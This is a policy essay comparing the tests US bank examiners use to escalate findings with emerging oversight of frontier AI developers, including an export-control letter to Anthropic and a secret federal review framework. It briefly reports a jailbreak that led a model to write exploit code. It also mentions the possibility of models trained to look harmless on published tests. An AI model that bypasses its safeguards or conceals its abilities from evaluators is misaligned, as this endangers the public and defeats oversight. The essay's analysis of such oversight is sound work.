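US bank examiners can raise a fault with a bank in several ways, from a suggestion the bank may ignore to a formal order backed by fines. In 2025 and 2026, regulators rewrote the tests for choosing among these options. The new tests depend mainly on how likely a fault is to harm the bank's finances. A supervisor of frontier AI who copied them would struggle with severe but unlikely disasters.

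### The steps from a suggestion to an order

| Step | What it is | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | An informal comment on a weakness | Nothing |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | A confidential finding | Correct the fault within a reasonable time |
| Matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) | The Federal Reserve's more urgent version of an MRA | Correct the fault at once |
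| Rating downgrade | A worse score on the five-point scale | Plan improvements, and perhaps pay more for deposit insurance |
| Enforcement order | A formal order, usually public | Obey it; fines can follow |

Examiners don't have to take these steps in sequence, and agencies often agree on an informal written plan with a bank before resorting to a formal order. A bank whose overall rating is downgraded to 3 or worse loses its "well managed" status, which it needs for its parent company to own an investment bank as well.

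The middle steps are fairly recent. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, writes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) that the nineteenth-century Comptroller of the Currency could close a national bank that broke the law but had almost no milder legal remedy, and so sometimes let violations pass. Congress added cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and fines in 1978. Tarullo also mentions that regulators have an unofficial step, withholding approval of a merger. Banks may fix faults much more diligently when they want a merger approved.

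In the Federal Register (2026), the OCC and the FDIC describe an MRA as a concern that a bank must correct, but say that failing to correct it is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, the usual ground for an order. To order the correction, an agency has to show that the original fault meets a higher standard, or find another ground such as a violation of law. A bank that ignores an MRA therefore risks a worse rating, but an order doesn't follow automatically.

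### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and had quadrupled in size within a few years. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured and could be lost if the bank failed, compared with about 45% across the industry. SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-dated government-backed bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and was looking for new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

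Examiners had found many of the relevant weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, counted 31 open supervisory findings at the time of the failure, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisory record on the subjects closest to the collapse ran as follows:

- November 2021: six findings on liquidity (the bank's ability to meet withdrawals), covering its stress tests, its emergency funding plans and its management of liquidity risk
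- May 2022: three findings, on weak oversight by the board, on risk management and on internal audit
- August 2022: a downgrade for management and controls, after which officials began drafting an informal agreement that they never finished
- November 2022: a finding on how the bank modelled its exposure to interest rates.

So SVB had sixteen months to put things right after the liquidity findings, but only four after the finding on interest rates. Tarullo faults the supervisors both for underestimating how severe the risks were and for acting slowly on the problems they did identify. They concentrated on SVB's process for managing liquidity and gave too little attention to the liquidity itself. When its models gave unfavourable results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its practices, and examiners did not respond quickly or firmly. In July 2022 SVB fell short of the cash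 buffer its own stress test required, and supervisors seem to have accepted the managers' explanation that the shortfall was only "operational".

SVB also looked sound by the official measures. It reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but its equity would have been minus $3 billion if its bonds had been counted at market value. The rules for a bank of its size let it exclude losses on those bonds from its regulatory capital until it sold them.

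It remains unclear who was responsible for the delays. Line examiners may have been too patient, or senior officials may have taken too long over proposals for tougher action. Tarullo reads the inspector general's report as evidence that the Federal Reserve's leaders had made formal action harder to start. Such judgments call for caution because outsiders rarely learn about banks whose problems examiners corrected in time, and a decision that looks negligent after a failure may have seemed reasonable when officials made it.

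### The Federal Reserve's new principles

The Federal Reserve changed its practice through an internal memo. Michelle Bowman, its Vice Chair for Supervision, had set out new priorities in August 2025, and a first statement of operating principles followed that October. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, replaced it in April 2026. Their instructions to staff include these:

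- Staff may issue an MRA or MRIA over a threat to safety only if the fault, left uncorrected, would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or has already caused such harm.
- An enforcement order over an unsafe practice needs an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, where abnormal means substantially higher than significant.
- Examiners should rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has corrected a fault, unless the audit function is poor or missing, or has not checked the correction.
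- Examiners should close a finding as soon as the bank has corrected the fault, without waiting to see whether the correction lasts. If it fails, they can issue a new finding.
- If a bank discovers its own fault and promptly begins a reasonable repair, examiners should normally treat the fault as an observation.

The last of these gives banks a reason to look for their own faults. It also removes the duty to finish fixing them, because an observation doesn't require any action. Examiners could presumably issue an MRA if the work stalled, but they would first have to notice.

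The memo by Guynn and Williams also sets the new limits on horizontal reviews of large banks. In the reviews that remain, examiners should measure each bank against supervisory expectations, not against the best bank in the group. It seems a clear improvement that the banks under review now receive the comparisons in confidence, and that examiners must describe each fault plainly enough for a typical bank employee to know what a corrected state would look like.

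The memo encourages banks to report examiners who depart from the principles, but it doesn't invite reports from anyone who thinks an examiner was too lenient. This adds to an imbalance that Tarullo describes, in which a bank notices every excessive demand but almost nobody outside the agency can see when examiners fail to make a demand they should have made.

Ratings changed as well. Since late 2025, a large bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity can count as "well managed" even if the Federal Reserve rates its governance and controls as deficient. Under this rule, SVB would probably have kept that status after its August 2022 downgrade. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve was reorganising supervision into five regions and planned to raise the size at which tougher standards begin.

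### The OCC and FDIC rule

The OCC and the FDIC put their tests into a regulation, which took effect on 2 November 2026 and covers the 986 institutions that the OCC supervises and the 2,700 under the FDIC. Under the Federal Register text, an agency may issue an MRA for a practice that is "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" if continuing it "could reasonably be expected to, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions", either "materially harm the financial condition of the institution" or expose the Deposit Insurance Fund to a material risk of loss. The agency may also issue one if an imprudent practice has already done material harm, or if the bank has committed "an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law or regulation".

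For an unsafe or unsound practice, the rule replaces "could reasonably be expected" with "likely".

| | Federal Reserve | OCC and FDIC |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Memo to staff | Binding regulation |
| Future harm needed for an MRA | Significant in probability and in size | Material, and reasonable to expect in foreseeable conditions |
| Future harm needed for an order over an unsafe practice | Abnormal in probability and in size | Material and likely |
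| Departure from prudent practice | Not a stated part of the test | Required, except for violations of law |
| Numbers | Staff estimate probability and size; a loss that leaves a bank less than "well capitalized" is clearly enough | The agencies declined to set any |
| Exceptions | The Vice Chair for Supervision may grant them | No such provision |

The OCC and FDIC test for an MRA seems fairly flexible, based on the Federal Register explanation. A "reasonably foreseeable" condition need not be the most probable one, so examiners can consider a range of possible futures. As a bank becomes larger or riskier, a smaller harm counts as material, and examiners may look at a single business line instead of the whole bank.

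The rule is much stricter about observations. A bank doesn't have to respond to one or show it to the board. Examiners may turn an observation into an MRA only if the bank or its circumstances have changed so that the weakness now meets the MRA standard. It isn't enough that the bank has ignored the observation through several examinations.

### Whether examiners should pursue weak processes

The new tests came out of an argument about "process" findings, which concern a bank's policies, paperwork and internal controls. Supporters of the rule told the OCC and the FDIC that a high percentage of findings concerned non-financial matters and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. One supporter argued that examiners had used MRAs to make policy in private, bank by bank, when agencies should have made it through public rules. The OCC expects banks to save more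 than $100 million a year, partly on consultants who charge up to $1,200 an hour.

Opponents replied that a weak process can be an early warning of a loss. A bank that doesn't test its emergency funding plan may lose nothing for years and then fail in a week. Opponents also feared that banks would improve their financial results by neglecting controls, and that a regulator who waited until harm was likely would often be too late to prevent it.

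The agencies answered in the Federal Register that these commenters had not demonstrated the link between poor procedures and later losses, and that the claim was inconsistent with supervisory experience. They offered no figures of their own. They said examiners can still mention a weak procedure in an observation, or issue an MRA if the weakness meets the test. They acknowledged that a narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks, but thought this unlikely because examiners would focus on the most serious ones.

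Both sides can cite SVB in their favor. As the reformers say, its examiners spent too much effort on process while the bank's finances deteriorated. But the process findings were correct, and the earliest came well before the losses. The agencies argue that their MRA test could have dealt with SVB, because in 2022 examiners could reasonably have foreseen a large rise in interest rates. That is probably true, but examiners did issue a finding on interest rates that year, and a clearer test for issuing findings does little to make a bank act on them.

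Timing would have mattered a great deal under the new rule. By late 2022, the losses on SVB's bonds might have met even the test for an order, which covers harm that has already happened. An order would have been most useful in November 2021, when examiners found the weak liquidity planning, but it would also have been hardest to justify then, because interest rates were still near zero and few people would have called a failure likely.

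The evidence on consistency gives the reformers some support. In the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, state and federal examiners disagreed most about a bank's management. A test based on financial harm may reduce such disagreements, but it could do so simply by leaving out the subjects on which examiners disagree.

### Two accounts of examiners' discretion

Tarullo defends discretion on the ground that regulators can't observe a bank's risk of failure, so they can't limit it directly. Instead they write rules about things they can measure, such as capital, and banks adapt to the rules. For example, an early international standard required capital against a promise to lend only if the promise lasted more than a year. Banks then offered many credit lines lasting just under a year. They complied with the rule while taking more risk than regulators had expected, and it took someone inside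 the bank to notice the added risk.

Under this argument, examiners should protect the level of safety the rules were meant to achieve, but should not quietly raise it or prescribe how a bank organises itself. Tarullo accepts that examiners have sometimes overreached, but calls a policy of addressing only "material financial risks" "badly misguided".

Tarullo doubts that better leaders would be enough. Leaders who want rigorous supervision issue lists of priorities, and examiners learn that working through the list is safest. An examiner who pursues an unlisted danger may neglect a listed one, and may be refused permission to act. If the bank learns of the refusal, it may stop listening to that examiner. A bank failure is improbable in any given year, whereas displeasing a superior has immediate consequences. Examiners can therefore make too many findings on minor listed matters and miss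 a danger that isn't on the list.

In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) argue from history that supervision is the use of discretion within deliberately broad rules, rather than simply a check on whether banks obey them. In their account, the government and the banks share the management of financial risk. Banks handle the everyday risks. The government has in effect guaranteed the financial system, through deposit insurance and less formal commitments, and can't give up control of the risk that remains. They expect each generation to renegotiate the boundary between rules and discretion.

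The two accounts suggest different readings of the 2026 changes. For Conti-Brown and Vanatta, a shift towards narrower discretion is one more move in a very old negotiation. Tarullo warns of "stealth deregulation", in which officials leave the published rules unchanged but enforce the intended level of safety less strictly. The OCC and FDIC rule is less open to that criticism than the Federal Reserve's memo, because the agencies published a draft and answered 36 comments.

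### A likely small loss and an unlikely large one

Suppose a bank with $1 billion of capital has two faults. An error in its loan software has a 60% chance of causing a $50 million loss, so its expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) is $30 million. A flaw in its payment system has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, mostly to other banks and their customers, so its expected loss is $1 billion. By this measure the payment flaw is more than thirty times as serious, but only the software error is likely to do harm.

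Self-interest won't lead the bank to correct this. Its owners can lose no more than the $1 billion they have invested, so the payment flaw's expected cost to them is at most $10 million, a third of the cost of the software error. They would have good reason to fix the software first.

A test of likely harm may catch only the software error. The payment flaw would fare differently under each of the new standards:

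- An OCC or FDIC examiner might be able to issue an MRA, if the event that triggers the flaw is reasonably foreseeable.
- The same agency would have difficulty ordering the repair, because the harm isn't likely. Its best argument would be that the flaw creates a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund.
- A Federal Reserve examiner would have to argue that 1% is a "significant" probability, or ask the Vice Chair for an exception.

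The deposit insurance argument is stronger than it looks, because the agency has to show only that the practice is likely to create a material risk of loss to the fund, not that the loss itself is likely. In the Federal Register, the agencies give the example of a bank with poor plans for emergency funding, which may be harmless until a crisis arrives. But this part of the test covers only losses to the fund, so it leaves out the $100 billion that would fall mostly on other people.

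Some commenters warned that a "likely" standard would stop examiners from addressing improbable but severe risks. The agencies kept the word, explaining that the chance of harm must be more than speculative or merely possible. They had asked for views on figures such as 10% and 51%, but refused to set a percentage. They also left the time period open and would let it depend partly on the size of the harm. A long period would partly address the commenters' concern, since a 1% chance each year becomes a 26% chance over thirty years.

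A regulator could instead let the required probability fall as the possible loss rises. If an expected loss of $30 million were enough to require a correction, the thresholds would be:

| Possible loss | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 60% |
| $1 billion | 3% |
| $100 billion | 0.03% |

One objection is that an examiner could justify almost any demand by imagining a large enough disaster, because nobody can tell a probability of 0.03% from one of 0.003%. The agencies had a similar concern when they rejected numerical tests as falsely precise. But the same uncertainty exists under a "likely" standard, where it favors the firm, because an examiner who can't estimate the probability can't show that the harm is likely.

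A workable compromise would be to ask for a plausible account of how the harm could happen, with some evidence, and to match the strength of the demand to its cost. In the payment example, a repair that cut the probability from 1% to 0.5% would reduce the expected loss by $500 million. If the repair cost $5 million, it would be worthwhile even if that estimate were far too high.

### Applying these tests to a frontier developer

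The greatest dangers from frontier AI resemble the payment flaw. Suppose an unreleased model can break into corporate networks, and examiners put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year. They could not call the harm likely. But if five developers each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years would be about 39%. An agency that judged each company separately might never find a likely harm, despite the substantial risk to the public.

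The bank tests are also a poor fit for AI because they measure harm to the firm and to a fund that insures its customers, whereas the AI laws cover harm to the public. California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" seems closer to the OCC and FDIC test for an MRA than to their test for an order. Conti-Brown and Vanatta's argument about remaining risk applies to AI as well, because the public would bear any damage the developer could not pay for, even though governments have not insured anyone against frontier AI.

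An AI law that let examiners require a correction only when a developer had departed from "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" would also be hard to apply to new dangerous capabilities. Banks have had centuries to develop such standards, but for a new capability there may be none, and a developer could reasonably say that it had violated nothing. An examiner would do better to ask whether the developer had taken precautions in proportion to the possible harm.

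Process findings would matter more at an AI developer than at a bank, because bank examiners can look at bad loans, falling earnings and withdrawals, while AI examiners would mostly find missing tests, unclear authority to stop a release, or access logs that nobody reads. If AI examiners could require corrections only after a measurable loss, or when one was likely, most of their findings would become optional observations. They could avoid the paperwork that bank reformers complain about by stating in each finding which harm the weak process might allow.

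The lighter treatment of self-reported faults is worth copying in part. Developers know more about their models than any examiner does, and fear of punishment could discourage them from reporting faults. An agency could promise not to fine companies for faults they report promptly, but still require them to correct those faults.

Relying on internal audit to confirm corrections would work less well at an AI developer than at a bank. Bank auditors belong to an established profession and often check things that an outsider could check again. At an AI developer, the people best able to confirm a correction may work closely with the team that trained the model, so examiners should probably repeat at least one important test themselves. They should also check that the correction still works after the developer updates the model, since a safeguard that works on one version may fail on the next.

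SVB's failure suggests that an AI agency would also need deadlines for its own officials. Tarullo discusses a clear procedure for requests to escalate a finding, with named decision-makers and time limits, similar to one GAO proposed after the 2023 failures. He expects only a modest benefit for banks, because examiners would still have career reasons not to request escalation. Deadlines might help more with AI, where a risk can grow within weeks. For example, a serious finding could go automatically to the head of the agency after 30 days, or before the developer gives the model to more of its staff, whichever comes first. The head could still decide to do nothing, but would have to give written reasons.

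## How non-binding guidance and voluntary access work in the United States

American companies often do what a regulator suggests even when the law would let them refuse. Bank examiners have relied on this for decades. In 2026 the federal government began to rely on it for frontier AI, although no federal statute lets officials examine a frontier developer. Statutes set out what an agency may do when a bank rejects its examiner's advice, but no such statute exists for frontier developers. In June of that year, the Commerce Department used export control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

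### Why firms follow guidance they may ignore

Nicholas Parrillo, a Yale law professor, interviewed 135 people from agencies, companies and advocacy groups for *Federal Agency Guidance* (2017), a report to the body that advises US agencies on procedure. They gave several reasons for following guidance that isn't binding:

- A firm may need the agency's approval. A company waiting for a permit loses money every month, so it would rather do what the guidance suggests than argue for an alternative.
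- A firm that the agency monitors closely will break some rule sooner or later. It wants officials to trust it when that happens.
- An enforcement case costs a firm legal fees and bad publicity even if it wins.
- Compliance staff inside the firm often favour following guidance, partly because their own professional standing depends on it.

These incentives vary a lot in strength. A company that needs an approval this year has little choice in practice but to follow the guidance, while one that seldom hears from the agency may ignore it and accept the risk.

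Parrillo also looked at why officials so rarely accept a different approach. It takes staff time to consider each request, and if one firm gets an exception, its rivals will ask for the same or complain of favouritism. The safest choice for a busy official is to follow the guidance as written. Guidance can therefore become rigid without anyone intending to coerce a firm. The interviewees were not a random sample, so the study is better evidence of how this pressure works than of how common it is.

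Banks have all of these incentives, and they also receive a confidential rating. A bank isn't allowed to publish its rating or compare it with a competitor's, so it can't easily tell whether its examiner is being unusually strict. It may also need approval for a merger.

In 2021, after a petition from two banking trade groups, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC adopted nearly identical rules called *Role of Supervisory Guidance*. The rules confirm that guidance lacks the force of law. Examiners may not issue a matter requiring attention, and the agencies may not issue an enforcement order, merely because a bank has departed from guidance. But examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice, including when they call a bank's practice unsafe, so the bank may not notice much difference.

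The rules seem to have changed habits less than their wording suggests. Four years later, the OCC still had to tell community banks that it had never required annual model validation, and in 2026 the agencies' new model guidance repeated the promise not to criticize banks for departing from guidance.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to set up a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber capabilities:

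1. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests, and its director decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing belongs in that category.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

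The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It also includes a standard clause saying that it creates no right enforceable in court. That clause matters more than usual here because a developer that thought officials were delaying its model without good reason could not sue under the order.

An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Critics had already objected that a voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice. Lawfare also notes that the order gave the lead to the security agencies. Until then, most of the government's testing of frontier models had been done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that works by agreement with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind,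 Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements, and that Anthropic and OpenAI already had them.

Outsiders now learn less about this testing. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if the developer declines to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risk. Companies that join could face more probing questions about their training data and the results of their own adversarial tests. A developer with something worrying to hide therefore has the strongest reason to stay out, unless it expects refusing to hurt it more than taking part would.

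### A framework that few companies have read

Officials completed the framework around the start of August but did not publish it. The Next Web reported that the test benchmarks and the threshold for coverage are classified. An official told reporters that the framework itself was not classified, but that the White House was not "going to broadcast" it to everyone.

Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that even the companies that officials briefed were essentially relying on memory. It also found no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before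 its release.

Keeping the framework secret is an odd way to influence companies. Ordinary guidance is useful because it is written down, so a compliance officer can show it to the engineers and record what the firm did. A company that officials never briefed can't follow the framework even if it wants to, and industry figures told Semafor that such companies might stay out of the reviews for that reason. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy helps the big developers that have seen the text, and noted that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

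Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In September it agreed to narrow its request. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records, a total of 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in November.

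One of those records is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information, as one of its grounds for withholding the document. This appears to conflict with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then, or the final text may contain classified passages.

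The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to look harmless on published tests and an attacker could learn from them which abilities worry the government most. But these risks hardly justify hiding who is covered or how long a review may last. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmarks classified while publishing a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether a review applies to them. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

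### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and well before the framework existed. The two models are built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank.

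On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not give specific details of the security concern.

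The government and Anthropic describe the danger very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. He said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

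Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. If so, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 became unavailable. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though its account is the more specific of the two. Its tests covered only the reported examples, so officials could still have feared that the technique would work for more dangerous requests.

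Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both "extraordinarily strong". By that account, Commerce had restricted a model whose original safeguards its own testing unit rated highly. The department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

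### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

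Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Using a model over the internet probably does not release any technology, because the user types a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but it restricted foreigners from all countries.

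Commerce could answer that a rival can train a copy of a model on a huge number of its answers, which is called distillation. The essay argues from the rule on releases to foreigners in the United States, which leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, recover the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chat with a model one.

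Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks, and that would support a ban on those answers. A ban on all foreign use depends on the further claim that the safeguards could not keep those answers from getting out, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already applied.

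### GPT-5.6 and "de facto" licensing

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch but began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said this was at the government's request and that such a process should not "become the long-term default". On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

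Conner, who also wrote that article, argues that the letter to Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that the framework is voluntary in name only. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had warned more cautiously in June that the order's mechanisms could become expectations that companies feel bound to meet. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's wording helps Conner's case because it describes the department as approving a product, as a licensing authority would. Paubox reports that Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

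Still, two episodes in one month are weak evidence of a settled system. A licensing authority normally has an application form, published criteria and a deadline for its decision, and the public record shows none of these here. No one outside the two organisations can say what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. OpenAI said it agreed because it saw cooperation as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

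Parrillo's interviews suggest that officials would not have needed to threaten anything. OpenAI will want to release many more models, it deals with the same officials each time, and it had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight. But the Anthropic case weakens a common reason to cooperate, which is to earn the government's trust. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before its release, and this did little to help the company three days later.

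Formal licensing would need authority from an existing or new statute, as another Just Security article points out, and courts would quickly block an attempt without it. Officials therefore have a reason to keep making informal requests, because a company that agrees to one has no order to challenge.

The latest step is also voluntary. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites a White House statement that US developers agreed on 4 December to set minimum standards for AI oversight by 31 January 2027 and to hire an external auditor to verify their models' safety. An auditor could add a useful outside check, but how useful will depend on whether the standards are demanding and whether anyone publishes the results.

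### New York's oversight office

New York is setting up an office that is closer to a conventional supervisor. The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts the office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which examines state-chartered banks and insurers. The office will work mainly from developers' reports and can write regulations that require more of them. When Governor Hochul announced the law in December 2025, the state said the office would assess large developers and issue annual reports.

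The size of the office's staff is unclear. Developers will share its costs, so its funding should be more secure than the federal programme's, because the executive order relies on money that agencies already have. The office may still be unable to hire people who can judge a difficult capability test. The department could lend it experienced bank examiners, who know how to question a company but not how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

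The Act does not expressly let the office inspect developers, but the office could still have considerable informal influence. It will deal with the same few companies every year, and a developer needs its agreement to report on in-house risks less often than quarterly. Even this small approval gives developers a reason to stay on good terms with the office. If the office published guidance on how much detail a safety framework should contain, most developers would probably follow it.

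### Guidance under a supervisory law and pressure from another law

| | Bank guidance | New York office | Federal AI framework | Export control letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the underlying law | Safe banks | Preventing catastrophic harm from AI | No statute; an executive order on AI and cybersecurity | Keeping sensitive technology from foreign adversaries |
| Can a firm read the standard? | Yes | The Act, yes; any regulations are still to come | No; officials briefed some firms but have not published it | The letter set none for safeguards |
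| If the firm refuses | Perhaps a worse rating; an order if the practice is unsafe | Penalties for breaking the Act | No stated penalty | Penalties for exporting without a licence |
| Appeal | Inside the agency, or in court against an order | State courts | No right under the order | Very limited court review |

A bank examiner has to connect a demand to the safety of the bank, and the bank can answer that its practice is safe, so both sides are arguing about the same thing. In the Anthropic case, officials were worried that anyone might bypass a safeguard, but the law they used concerns foreigners. Read literally, the letter allowed a criminal in Ohio to use Fable 5 but barred a French researcher at Anthropic, on a work visa, from helping to repair it. Commerce lifted the controls after the company improved its classifier, though that improvement has no obvious bearing on whether using the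 model is an export.

Using an unrelated law did let Commerce act quickly. It sent its letter three days after the release, whereas the OCC and FDIC took about a year to finish their rule on examiners' findings. Few people would want to wait that long if a model could disable a power grid. The letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar letter could restrict a model that a developer used only in-house, provided the government knew the model existed.

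The main drawback is that nobody can tell whether officials treat companies alike. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to call the company a supply chain risk. The restriction may have rested entirely on the jailbreak, but secrecy kept officials from proving it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that approvals have the same problem, because the public can't know whether a model passed because it was safe or because its developer had friends in government.

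Appeals are hard in both bank supervision and export control. Since 1994 Congress has required bank regulators to offer an internal appeal against important supervisory decisions, but Julie Andersen Hill found in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015) that banks seldom use it. A developer that gets an export control letter has even less recourse, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. The developer can mainly argue that the decision was unconstitutional or that Commerce exceeded its powers. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the company probably had little left to gain from the suit.

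Congress could keep the speed and remove much of the arbitrariness. A proposal in War on the Rocks would create a review agency that had to prove its case with an independently validated finding and a written decision. Its orders would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. If the law had allowed a temporary restriction of 14 days, Commerce could still have acted on 12 June. By 26 June, it would have had to show that the jailbreak gave attackers something they could not get from other models, or let Fable 5 return. Anthropic has said it supports letting the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent statutory process, so at least one developer would accept such a law in principle.

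## Data protection enforcement against AI companies

European data protection authorities were questioning AI companies well before any law on frontier AI took effect. They enforce their own law, the GDPR, which gives companies a right to appeal, whereas the US officials who confronted Anthropic in June 2026 had to use a law about exports. The European authorities have used the GDPR to block chatbots and fine the companies that make them. In March 2026 an Italian court annulled the best known of those fines, €15 million against OpenAI, without considering whether the company had broken the law.

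### How an authority picks and pursues a case

Under the GDPR, anyone who thinks a company has misused their data can complain to a data protection authority for free, and can go to court if the authority ignores the complaint for three months. An authority can also open an inquiry on its own initiative, such as after a news report or a data breach. The authority usually starts with written questions, and may then conduct an audit or test the product.

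If the authority finds a problem, it can talk to the company informally, warn it that a plan would probably break the law, reprimand it for something it has already done, order it to change or stop, or fine it. It doesn't have to try the milder steps first. Italy's authority, the Garante, began a technical analysis in July 2025 after a consumer group in Bolzano complained about a feature of Facebook's Android app that gained access to photos on people's phones. Sixteen months later, Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026) reported that the Garante had fined Meta's Irish company and given it 60 days to switch the feature off by default.

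Few complaints to the Garante end in a fine. According to its *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), a summary of its annual report, the authority responded to 4,288 formal complaints and 145,846 less formal reports in 2025. It carried out 130 inspections and adopted 506 corrective or punitive measures, but the summary does not give the number of fines. If all 506 measures had been fines resulting from formal complaints, about 12% of those complaints would have ended in a fine, and the real share is probably much lower.

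Totals for the whole of Europe are less informative. National authorities imposed €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, but Ireland accounted for €531 million of that, almost all from one decision against TikTok. PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report* (2026) takes the €1.15 billion figure from *Clarity in action* (2026), the annual report of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together and issues common guidance.

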